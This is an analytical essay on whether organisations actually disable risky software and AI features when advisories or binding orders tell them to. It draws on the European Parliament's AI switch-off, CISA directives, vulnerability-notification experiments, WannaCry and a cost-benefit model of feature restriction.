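# Do organisations switch off risky AI features when told to?

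## What it means to tell an organisation to switch a feature off

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled the AI features built into the devices it issues to lawmakers and staff. The features included writing assistants, text summarisers and virtual assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). In an email quoted in Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, the Parliament's support desk said that some of the features sent data to outside servers and that it was safer to keep them off until it knew how much data was being sent.

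Security agencies, analysts and software companies were telling organisations to switch off useful but dangerous software features well before AI assistants arrived on office machines. These features included the small programs that run inside Office documents, web browser add-ons, and the service that lets Windows print. Such an instruction is easy to write, but whether it lowers risk depends on what the people who receive it do. That matters for AI because one way of dealing with a risky capability is to ship it anyway and leave customers to restrict it.

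### Who gives the instruction, and whom it binds

A *provider* is the company that makes an AI system or a piece of software, though "supplier" is more usual for ordinary software. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system someone else made. The Parliament is a deployer, and it imposed a *capability restriction*, which means lowering risk by turning off, blocking or narrowing something a system can do.

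An *advisory* is published security advice that the recipient is free to ignore, while a *binding order* has legal or administrative force. An organisation can be told to do the same thing by either means, as happened in 2021 with a fault in the print spooler, the Windows service that manages printing. Attackers could use the fault, nicknamed PrintNightmare, to take control of a machine. On 30 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *PrintNightmare, Critical Windows Print Spooler Vulnerability* (2021), which encouraged administrators to disable the spooler on machines that do not print and on domain controllers, the servers that handle logins and permissions for a whole Windows network. Thirteen days later, with several groups of attackers already exploiting the fault, CISA issued a binding order, the emergency directive *ED 21-04*, which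 gave federal civilian agencies until the end of the following day to disable the spooler on every domain controller.

For everybody else the directive was still advice, as the press release that CISA (2021) put out with it merely encouraged other organisations to protect their networks. Whether an instruction is binding therefore depends on who receives it. This is also true of CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency's current standing order on fixing known faults. Federal civilian agencies must follow it, while the notice from CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any other organisation as a source of "practical tools".

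An order can be binding without carrying a penalty. As ExecutiveGov notes, the 2026 order replaced two earlier ones, including CISA's *BOD 22-01*. CISA granted no waivers or exceptions under that earlier order, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies that missed its deadlines faced no penalty and only had to report their status. Australia has a similar instrument and has used it on an AI product. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a February 2025 direction that required government bodies to block and remove everything made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

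A *default* is the state a feature is in when nobody has changed its setting. An *exception* is permission for some users or machines to keep a feature that is off for the rest. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Restrict Microsoft Office macros*, macros (small programs inside Office documents) are off by default, with an exception for users who have a demonstrated business requirement. Users cannot change the setting themselves. Binding orders can also allow exceptions. Cyber Daily reports that an Australian direction of October 2025 to remove a list of banned products allows exemptions for "legitimate business reasons". Exceptions make compliance hard to judge from outside, because an organisation that has granted them to half its staff can still truthfully report that it has a restriction in place.

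### Patches and switch-offs

Many security instructions are to install a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the fault and is supposed to leave the feature working. This is much easier to accept than switching the feature off. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats patching as preventive maintenance and "a cost of doing business". Organisations patch so that they can keep using the technology.

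Switching a feature off takes away something people use. In a note on a later spooler fault for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, Dormann gives two short commands that disable the service and says that the machine can then no longer print, locally or over a network. Most users forget about a patch after some testing and perhaps a restart, whereas they notice a missing feature every time they try to use it, so the pressure to switch it back on continues.

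The line between a patch and a capability restriction is a little blurred. Microsoft's patch for PrintNightmare also restricted a capability by changing a default. Microsoft's *KB5005010* explains that once an organisation installed the patch, only administrators could install printer drivers on a print server, whereas designated printer operators had been able to before. Sophos, a security company, found that the patch stopped several known ways of exploiting the fault but not all of them, and advised customers to install it and still leave the spooler off if they possibly could. Organisations that had patched therefore still had to decide whether they could do without printing.

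CISA's directive was urgent but required agencies to give up fairly little. They had to disable the print spooler on domain controllers, but few people print from those. On every other Windows machine, agencies could either disable the spooler or adopt one of two tighter rules on installing printer drivers, both of which left printing intact.

The Parliament could not rely on a patch, because some of its AI features worked by sending data to a server. Unless the providers moved that processing onto the device, the Parliament could only leave the features on or switch them off. It matters a good deal how often AI risks are of this kind, because the long record of organisations installing patches is a poor guide to what they do in such cases.

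### Six steps from an instruction to lower risk

Between the instruction and any reduction in risk lie six steps.

1. The instruction reaches someone able to act on it. A small firm may have nobody who reads advisories. A large one may have plenty of readers and none with authority over the machines, especially if another company runs them. The 2021 directive covered systems that outside companies hosted for federal agencies, and it left the agencies to chase those companies themselves.

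2. The organisation decides to comply. An advisory leaves this decision open. A binding order narrows it, though an agency that expects no penalty can still let a deadline slide.

3. A working setting exists. The spooler had one. A feature may instead have a switch that covers only part of what it does, or none at all, and in that case the deployer has to wait for the provider or drop the whole product.

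4. The organisation applies the setting everywhere. Deciding on a policy does not put it on the machines, and CISA required agencies to check that the new settings had actually arrived.

5. The setting stays applied. Here the directive contained a small technical warning: an administrator who merely stops the spooler will find it running again after the next reboot, and has to disable it as well. Agencies also needed controls to catch new machines, and old ones that had been off the network, before they connected.

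6. Neither staff nor attackers move to another route. This move is *substitution*. Five months after the Parliament's decision, Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reported that lawmakers and their assistants were using public chatbots to help write legislation, that about 20% of staff used AI every day, and that the Parliament was building a platform of its own to bring the habit under control. None of this proves that the switch-off sent anyone to a chatbot, since people may have been using them all along. But that route was open.

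Failure at any one of these steps leaves risk in place, and modest failures add up quickly. Suppose that, of the cases that get as far as each step, a fraction *p* gets through it. The share that gets through all six is then

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

With 90% success at every step, the product is about 53%, and with 80% it is about 26%. These percentages are only illustrations. If no working setting exists, *p*₃ is zero and so is the product, however willing everybody was. An extra ten percentage points matter more at a weak step, since going from 50% to 60% raises the product by a fifth, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only a ninth.

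The formula overstates the benefit in two ways. First, risk inside an organisation does not fall in proportion to the number of machines fixed, because an attacker may need only one. CISA was worried about the spooler because the fault let an attacker quickly take over an organisation's entire system of identities and logins. An agency that fixed 99 domain controllers out of 100 could still have faced most of its original risk. This matters less across a whole economy, because if 99 organisations out of 100 comply fully, most of them really are safer. Second, the effect of the last step can be negative. If staff give up a built-in assistant that sends some data to a known company and start pasting whole documents into a chatbot nobody has vetted, the restriction has raised the risk.

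### What each kind of evidence can hide

No single measurement covers all six steps. The evidence comes in four kinds, each of which can look reassuring when little has changed.

The easiest way to find out whether an organisation has switched a feature off is to ask it. Surveys and other self-reports are often the only way to learn about a decision, or about a setting that no outsider can see. The 2021 directive also relied on self-reports. Each department's chief information officer or an equivalent had to attest to CISA, by noon on the day after the final deadline, that every required action was complete. But an officer can attest only for machines the department knows it has, and forgotten machines are the most likely to be unfixed. In voluntary surveys, organisations with something good to report are probably also more likely to answer, and their answers can be ambiguous. "We block macros"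 can mean a locked setting on every computer or a sentence in the staff handbook.

An outside scan probes the machines an organisation exposes to the internet and records how they respond, so it does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory. But CISA warned agencies that its own scanning service misses any fault that takes internal access or credentials to detect. Scans therefore miss many of the features that organisations are told to switch off. They cannot show whether Word will run a macro on a particular laptop, or whether the assistant on a phone is summarising confidential email. If a machine drops out of the results, it may have been fixed, unplugged or hidden behind a firewall, and the scan cannot show which.

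Records of attacks come closest to measuring harm. But CISA put the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers had ever publicly exploited at less than 4%, so if no attack follows a warning, the most likely explanation is often that none was coming. The records also omit attacks nobody noticed. They tend to sort attacks by method, so a fall in attacks through macros looks the same whether the attackers gave up or found another way in. For a concern like the Parliament's, the records may not help at all, because a feature that sends documents to its provider as designed produces no incident to record.

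Before-and-after comparisons measure the same thing before and after an instruction or a change in a default. They are the best of the four for judging cause, but other changes made at the same time can easily distort them. In the spooler case, federal agencies had a single week to disable the service on domain controllers, tighten the settings on other Windows machines and install the patch on all of them. If break-ins had fallen afterwards, nobody could have said which measure was responsible. Agencies also tend to issue urgent orders when attacks are surging, and some surges would have subsided on their own, so a fall after an order may not be due to the order. Comparing against similar organisations that never received the instruction would help with both problems, but such organisations are hard to find when the warning is public.

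Much of the data on compliance concerns patching, partly because CISA has kept a catalogue of faults under active attack since 2021 and has required federal agencies to report on them. These data show how responsive organisations are to instructions. They show willingness to lose a feature only indirectly, because CISA adds a fault to the catalogue only if a clear remedy exists, such as an update from the supplier. The catalogue therefore leans towards cases in which the organisation keeps the feature. However, if an agency could not apply the remedy in time, BOD 22-01 required it to take the machine off the network, which is a real loss.

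Patching figures can overstate or understate how readily an organisation will switch a feature off. Turning something off is often quicker than updating it. The 2021 directive allowed one day to disable the spooler on domain controllers and a week to install the patch, so an organisation with a poor patching record might still manage a switch-off overnight. But an organisation with an excellent record might refuse, because it has never had to give up something its staff liked.

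## Warnings, alerts and binding orders: who acts and how fast

Before an organisation can comply with an instruction, somebody there has to receive it. Researchers can test this step by scanning the internet for a fault, emailing the owners of some affected machines but not others, and continuing to scan to see who fixes it.

### Emails and letters from researchers

Heartbleed was a fault in software that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Three weeks after it became public in April 2014, researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They left out devices whose owners probably had no way to patch them, and found 4,648 email contacts for the networks that held most of the rest. They split the contacts at random into two halves and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May,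 so the second half served as a control group for nine days.

A day after the first emails went out, 20.6% of the first half had begun to patch, against 10.8% of the second. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had raised the share by about 13 percentage points. Most recipients had still done nothing, and many of those who patched would have done so anyway. Both halves later levelled off at around 57%. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of such campaigns, lists this result as "57% mitigated", but the figure is the share of contacts who patched at least one machine, whether or not the email prompted them.

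The researchers also sent a short survey to contacts who had replied warmly, and 17 answered. All 17 had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email arrived. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control those machines or that their own scans had missed them. This was a small group of friendly contacts, but a lack of awareness of Heartbleed did not explain why they still had vulnerable machines.

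Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran a more elaborate experiment with three kinds of fault. Some networks had industrial control systems open to anyone on the internet. Others had services that a firewall seemed to block under the older internet addressing system but not under the newer one, IPv6. The rest had machines that attackers could use to magnify floods of junk traffic. For each fault, the researchers emailed some networks' contacts directly, reported other cases to national computer emergency teams or to the American team, US-CERT, and sent no warnings about a control group.

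Writing directly to the network's contact, with full details in the message, worked best. After two weeks, these contacts had fixed exposed control systems at three times the control group's rate and the IPv6 problem at 2.4 times. The emails had little effect on the traffic amplifiers. These are multiples of a very low rate, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* reports that at most 18% of those notified did anything. Those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and a second email to people who had ignored the first achieved nothing. The cases sent to US-CERT fared no better than the control group, and Li and colleagues suspected that US-CERT had never passed them on.

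This experiment is closer to a switch-off than Heartbleed was, because owners usually deal with an exposed control system or an open service by cutting off access to it. That is a capability restriction, though few owners would miss the access. Even so, six of the people who replied to the IPv6 warning said the difference between the two systems was deliberate.

National teams can do much better than US-CERT did. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three rounds of warnings about name servers (the machines that look up internet addresses) that accepted changes to their records without a secure check. In one round, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a website where each team could compare its progress with the others'. By the end of the campaign, owners had fixed 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable name servers. Since about half the servers accounted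 for nearly all the domains, a fairly small number of large operators probably made most of the improvement. The percentages are totals over a long campaign and include fixes that would have happened without it, so they are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' multiples.

Warnings often never reach the owner. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign that sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications, of which owners received 2,064, or 5.8%. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives a little over 2%, which helps explain why the campaign barely raised the overall fix rate.

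*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports how website operators responded when warnings reached them. The researchers collected addresses by hand for 1,359 German operators whose sites were accidentally leaking information, and fewer than 2% of their messages were undeliverable. Within a month, 48.9% of the contacted operators had fixed the leak, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The fix rate was up to 25 percentage points higher for letters than for emails. Explaining the danger more fully did not help, and in some cases operators who received the fuller explanation by letter were less likely to act.

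The best result any of these experiments achieved against a control group was a gap of almost 45 percentage points. Nobody wanted to keep the fault in that trial, and the researchers took unusual care over contact addresses, but about half the recipients still did nothing. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem into reaching the right party and then giving that party a reason to act, and better addresses help only with the first.

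### The health service alerts before WannaCry

A public body should find it easier than an outsider to get organisations in its own system to act on a warning. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a fault in Windows. NHS Digital, which handled information technology for England's public health service, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospital trusts to install it. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used the fault to spread ransomware, software that locks a victim's machines and demands payment.

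The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the WannaCry cyberattack locked staff at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts out of their devices and disrupted at least 46 more. It also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected devices ran a version of Windows that a patch would have protected.

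Before the attack, the Department of Health had no formal way of finding out whether trusts had followed the alerts, and nobody knows what share did. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts on site and none had passed, but it could not make any of them act. The infection figures, 34 trusts infected and 202 not, don't show which trusts complied. One unpatched machine could let WannaCry into a trust that had patched nearly everything, and the right firewall settings could protect a trust that had patched nothing. A security researcher also found a way to stop the attack that same evening, before it had reached every trust it might have.

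Trusts also had to divide their attention among many alerts. NHS Digital issued 39 between March and May, roughly three a week, and after the attack health service leaders asked every trust's board to make sure it had implemented all of them. Larger trusts seem to have struggled more. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust, and some trusts told the National Audit Office that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to look after.

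Some trusts could not patch everything. About 5% of the health service's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches. Some of these were scanners with XP built in, which were generally managed by their suppliers, so trusts could not follow an instruction to patch them. A trust could instead disconnect such a machine from the network, but staff then had to carry the results around by hand.

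Once the WannaCry attack was under way, some trusts that it had not infected quickly shut down their email and other systems on their own initiative, because central advice had not reached them in time. Staff went back to pen and paper. Closing email also cut trusts off from the national bodies that were trying to advise them, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead. An organisation that will not disconnect a scanner from its network before an attack may shut down its whole email system during one, when the shutdown adds to the damage.

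The same day, NHS England's emergency teams required every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or, if WannaCry had hit it, had carried out repairs. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of GP practices had the necessary patches. Nobody can separate the effect of this checking from the effect of the attack itself, which was front-page news.

### One list, two kinds of recipient

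CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws under active attack, allows a better comparison. Each entry gives a deadline for fixing the flaw. Under Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created the catalogue, federal civilian agencies had to meet that deadline, while for everyone else it was advisory.

In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) compared listed and unlisted flaws for Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet for security weaknesses. The data covered about 1.4 million organisations in 2023. Half of all detected cases of a listed flaw were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws. Organisations fixed only 40% of listed cases by CISA's deadline, which since spring 2022 had usually been three weeks.

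Federal agencies did better than other organisations, but press accounts have confused the size of their advantage. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline in relative terms, an absolute gap of about 15 percentage points. The lower figure of 56% comes from a footnote in which Edwards works through a single example, critical flaws with a one-week deadline. Agencies fixed 53.6% of those in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%, so the agencies' share was about 56% higher. Both figures are correct, but 63% measures the overall advantage.

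Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024) wrongly states that agencies fix flaws "a full 65% faster". Edwards measured how many flaws agencies fixed on time, not how fast they worked. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reports the 63% correctly but presents the 40% as a share of organisations, when it is a share of flaws.

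The footnote's example also shows that a binding order can fall far short of guaranteeing that the work gets done. The flaws were critical and under active attack, and federal agencies had a legal duty to fix them within a week, but they missed the deadline nearly half the time. Some of the late cases may have been less dangerous than they looked from outside, since an agency can protect a machine in ways that a scan does not detect.

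### How much of the difference the list and the order explain

The list accounts for only part of the gap between 174 and 621 days, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, and those tend to be serious. In Bitsight's sample, nearly 60% of listed flaws had the top severity rating, compared with about 30% of the others. When Edwards compared flaws of the same severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws, being listed made almost no difference.

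Besides severity, outside pressure muddies the comparison. A flaw under active attack would get news coverage, supplier warnings and worried calls from customers even without a catalogue. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times as fast, on average, if ransomware gangs were known to use them, which suggests that fear of ransomware drove them more than respect for CISA did. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025 organisations fixed about 12% of the cases in the records of Qualys, a security software company, before CISA listed the flaw.

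Severity and publicity can less easily explain the federal advantage, because both groups faced the same listed flaws. But the groups differ in other ways. Many federal agencies are large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster, even though they were also more likely to have one. CISA also scans agencies' internet-facing machines and collects reports from agencies, so they get help and scrutiny along with the order. The non-federal group includes schools and charities with hardly any security staff.

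One comparison suggests that the order made federal agencies faster. BOD 22-01 did not bind state and local governments. Bitsight found that the government sector as a whole, which includes both them and federal agencies, was slow to fix flaws, and Edwards infers that state and local bodies lowered the average. If so, being part of government does not by itself explain why federal agencies are quick. Edwards compares agencies with other organisations only on listed flaws. Comparing them on unlisted flaws would be a stronger test, because if agencies were just as far ahead there, the order would explain little of their speed.

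This kind of evidence does not allow a precise estimate, but an effect below 15 percentage points is plausible. The order carried no penalty, so it can only have worked through duty, reporting and scrutiny.

The averages also don't show how much compliance varied by flaw. Organisations met the deadline more than 60% of the time for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, and about 9% of the time for a critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server. For sixteen of the listed flaws in the data, nobody met the deadline. Owners met CISA's deadline for Heartbleed in 0.44% of cases. That flaw was almost a decade old by then, and anyone still running software that contained it had already ignored many warnings.

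### Where the 43 days come from

Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix listed flaws in 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Over the same period, the share of listed flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations of all kinds, so these figures do not measure how well federal agencies obey CISA.

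Qualys supplied data for Verizon's report, and Abbasi gives Qualys's own median as 9 days. Verizon, Qualys and Bitsight, whose median is 174 days, therefore give three different medians for what sounds like the same measure.

| Source | Organisations | What the figure measures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | About 1.4 million, seen from outside, 2023 | Time from Bitsight's detection of a listed flaw to its fix | 174 days |
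| Verizon, in CyberScoop | More than 13,000, 2025 | Time until a listed flaw was fully patched | 43 days |
| Abbasi | Those in Qualys's records, 2025 | Time from detection to closure of a case | 9 days |

The figures are compatible. Qualys's records cover organisations where somebody is looking for flaws, while Bitsight's scans also cover organisations where nobody is. It also takes longer to patch every affected machine than to patch a typical one. An organisation that fixes 95 laptops in a week and the last five in two months can report a median of a few days and still be exposed for two months. The longer figure is the relevant one if an attacker needs only one machine.

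Abbasi attributes the bad year to the number of cases, which rose by 78% in a year to 527 million. The 9-day median did not change, and organisations closed more cases than ever, but the share still open four weeks after listing rose from 27% to 35%. Qualys sells security software, and Abbasi concludes that organisations need to automate their fixes, so some caution is in order. Still, it is hard to dispute that compliance can get worse without anyone becoming less willing, if instructions arrive faster than people can carry them out.

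### Three days for the worst flaws

BOD 26-04, the order now in force, requires faster fixes for fewer flaws. The deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total rather than partial control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Agencies can leave the lowest-risk flaws until the machine's next major upgrade. CISA gave attackers' growing use of AI as one reason for the shorter deadlines, since it may reduce the time between a patch and the first attacks.

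According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the guidance that came with the order says an agency should work out within two hours of a listing whether the three-day limit applies, collect evidence and install critical patches within a day, and produce a report on any break-in by the end of the third day. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Bitsight's figures give this view some support, because they show that agencies often missed a one-week limit.

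The new order addresses the problem the health service had in 2017, when nobody could tell who had complied. Agencies must keep giving CISA access to scan their systems and must confirm every quarter which of their addresses are open to the internet. They must also hand over their policies on fixing flaws if CISA asks, according to SecurityWeek. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so it is too early for figures on how many can meet them. Verizon's 43 days and Abbasi's figures describe 2025, so they don't measure the order's effect.

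BOD 26-04 also gives agencies a reason to restrict what their machines can do. The deadline depends on exposure, so an agency can choose to take a machine off the internet and get more time to patch it. Members of the public and staff who used the machine from outside would lose access, but disconnecting it may be easier than rushing out an untested patch in three days.

### Orders to disconnect a product

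CISA has sometimes left agencies no such choice. In January 2024 attackers were exploiting flaws in two products from the software company Ivanti. One of them, Connect Secure, lets staff reach their office network from elsewhere. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-01* first required federal civilian agencies to apply Ivanti's stopgap. On 31 January CISA ordered them to disconnect every copy of both products by the end of 2 February.

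Losing remote access at two days' notice is a much bigger sacrifice than turning off printing on a server that nobody prints from. But the order allowed agencies to reconnect the products after resetting them, rebuilding them with updated software, and replacing the passwords, keys and certificates that attackers might have stolen. Agencies could also buy remote access from another company instead of going back to Ivanti. They therefore lost a particular product, possibly for a short time, and were free to restore remote access. An organisation has a harder decision to make when the dangerous part is what it bought the software for.

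## How an organisation weighs a useful feature against a possible breach

An organisation in that position has to compare something it uses every working day with a loss it may never suffer. In money terms, switching the feature off pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *V* + *C*.

Here *p* is the chance of an incident through the feature in any one year, *L* is what the incident would cost the organisation, and *r* is the share of that loss that switching off would prevent. This share is below 1 because staff and attackers may move to another route. *V* is the yearly value of the feature, and *C* is the cost of switching it off, including testing, retraining and anything that breaks. Most of *C* is a one-off, so an organisation that expects the setting to last five years should count a fifth of it each year.

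### An illustrative example

As an invented example, a firm with 200 staff faces a 1% yearly chance of an incident that would cost it $2 million. Switching the feature off would prevent 80% of that loss, and the change itself costs nothing, so the expected benefit is 0.01 × $2,000,000 × 0.8 = $16,000 a year. If the feature is worth $150 a year to the firm per employee, *V* is $30,000. That is more than the benefit of switching off, so the firm should leave the feature on, even if everyone there agrees that it is dangerous.

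The answer is sensitive to both *p* and *L*. With the other numbers fixed, the firm should switch the feature off once *p* passes 1.875%, and few firms could tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. If *L* were that high, the benefit of switching off would be about $39,000 and the firm should do it, though a firm of 200 people would probably lose less than the average.

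The firm can exempt some of the 200 people from the restriction. Suppose 20 of them account for $24,000 of the value and the other 180 for $6,000. If the firm exempts the 20, it gives up $6,000 of work, so the restriction is worthwhile if it still provides more than 37.5% of its original $16,000 benefit. It may not provide that much, because an attacker can target one of the 20.

### Losses that fall on other people

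The $2 million covers only the firm's own losses. A breach might also expose customers' records, or give attackers a trusted email account from which to attack the firm's suppliers. Suppose these outsiders would lose another $3 million. Switching the feature off then prevents 0.01 × $5,000,000 × 0.8 = $40,000 of expected loss a year, at a cost of $30,000 in lost work. Society would benefit overall, but the firm would still lose more than it gained.

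Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an *externality*. In the example it comes to $24,000 a year. Better information would not remove it, because for any *p* between 0.75% and 1.875%, a well-informed firm acting in its own interest will keep a feature that society would be better off without. WannaCry imposed costs of this kind on patients, who had no say in whether their hospital installed the patch.

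An advisory can correct a firm's estimate of *p* but does not change who bears the loss, whereas legal liability can. In the example, the firm would have to bear more than $1.75 million of the outsiders' $3 million before switching off became worthwhile. A binding order takes the decision away from the firm, but whoever writes the order must then estimate *V*, which the firm knows better. Outsiders may also benefit from the feature, such as through quicker answers for customers, and a regulator who ignored those benefits would order too many features switched off.

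### Why ignoring advice can be sensible

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are usually rational to ignore security advice, although security specialists often blame laziness or ignorance. He was writing about individual internet users, but his test has the same form as the rule for firms. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers.

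One of Herley's examples is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a site such as a bank's to collect passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Somebody who spent a minute a day checking addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much, even if the checking stopped every attack. Herley put the direct financial losses at $60 million a year in the United States, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks refunded almost all of it.

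Everyone who follows security advice spends time and effort on it, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Advisers tend to overlook this because they describe the worst case, which for phishing was about 270 times as bad as the average. They also ignore the value of other people's time. At twice the US minimum wage, a minute a day from every American internet user was worth $15.9 billion a year. Herley still wanted people to follow some advice, but he wanted advisers to rank it, drop whatever was out of date, and aim the rest at the people most at risk.

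Only part of this applies to firms. When an administrator locks a setting centrally, nobody spends a minute a day on it, so the main drawback is losing the feature. A firm that loses its customer database also has no bank to refund it. But the people who issue security advisories, like Herley's advisers, don't bear the loss when their advice interrupts work, so they have little reason to count it.

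### Rare losses and unknown odds

The usual reply to Herley is that people underestimate rare, large losses and cannot judge *p*. Securosis' *Mogull's Law*, a security analyst's post, makes the first point, that people quickly lose interest in severe but infrequent dangers.

Second, a firm's own experience barely helps it choose. The firm in the example should keep the feature if the yearly risk of an incident is 1% and drop it if the risk is 3%. But ten years without an incident are nearly as likely at 3% (a 74% chance) as at 1% (90%). Herley accepted that data on *p* were missing, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that advisers who cannot show how much harm they prevent have no basis for calling users irrational.

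Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested what people do when they know the odds. Online workers received a simulated bank account that could pay them up to $5. The researchers told them the chance that the account would be hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and offered them an extra login check by text message, which would block either 50% or 90% of attacks. The check's only drawback was the time it took, which the researchers valued at $4.97 an hour.

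In the first round, 48% of participants made the best choice, about the same as chance, and this rose to 58% in the second. Two-thirds of participants took the check at the lowest risk, where it was never worth the time, and more than a third declined it at the highest risk, where it always was. Participants tended to repeat their first-round choice, whatever it had been.

These results fit neither side very well, because people who rationally rejected poor bargains and people who neglected small risks would both have skipped the check at 1%. But the researchers told participants the risk was 1%, and most people who face a rare danger are not told the odds. Nobody could lose more than $5, so the experiment is weak evidence about large losses. It does suggest that an accurate figure for *p* would not be enough for good decisions.

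Large losses are a further problem for the expected-loss rule, which treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $20,000. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should pay more than $20,000 to avoid that risk. Its owners may not want to pay that much, since bankruptcy limits what they can lose and leaves creditors and customers with the rest of the loss.

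### The compliance budget

Employees make a similar calculation. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 people at two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008), asking why they did or did not follow security policies. Much depended on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the individual employee, which may be quite different from those for the firm.

The *compliance budget* is the limited amount of trouble that an employee will accept for security. University College London's case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, says that firms should manage it "like any other finite corporate resource". According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden an employee perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and burdens add up across tasks.

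If this is right, an organisation should judge switch-offs together. A restriction that passes the test on its own may use up patience that the organisation needs for a more valuable one. In the extreme case Herley described, users have no effort to spare and can take on new advice only by dropping something else. Whole organisations may have a similar limit, and the stream of alerts before WannaCry may have brought England's hospital trusts close to it. An organisation can conserve that patience by starting with features that nobody will miss.

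Seventeen interviews are limited evidence, and they provide no unit for measuring the budget. But the basic conflict also appears in larger studies. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that their reasons for not complying included a perceived clash between security and productive work.

### Who decides inside the firm

The rule compares two losses that usually fall on different people. A security team can expect the blame for a breach, while a business unit, such as sales or accounts, loses the work if the feature is switched off. If each group cared only about its own loss, the security team would switch off every feature with any risk, and the business unit would switch off none. The decision would then depend on who controlled the setting rather than on the $16,000 and the $30,000.

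How firms pay for incidents can widen the split. Securosis observed that most of the money came from a central response budget, and suggested charging business units for the incidents they cause. In the example, a unit that had to pay would count the $16,000 as well as the $30,000. It would still keep the feature, which is the right decision for the firm. It would also still ignore the outsiders' $24,000, because moving costs within a firm doesn't make the firm bear the costs that fall on outsiders.

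Practitioners describe the conflict in similar terms. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting of security staff from industry, one participant said that where security practices had failed, it was almost always because the business would not allow time for them. Managers had responded by requiring someone from the business to be present when they chose the practices. Another suggestion was to tie part of executives' pay to security. People interviewed for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a study of the German software industry, also said that security competed with new functions for priority and money.

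*Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed managers in several countries. The vast majority called their organisation's security measures essential, and few called them a hindrance to productivity. Answers hardly varied with company size. But the questions were about security measures in general, and a manager can sincerely approve of those while refusing to give up a particular feature.

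### What it costs to act

The example set *C* to zero, but business units have good reason to doubt that figure. On 17 November 2026 a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". AI had recently helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after the patching, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Several other sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

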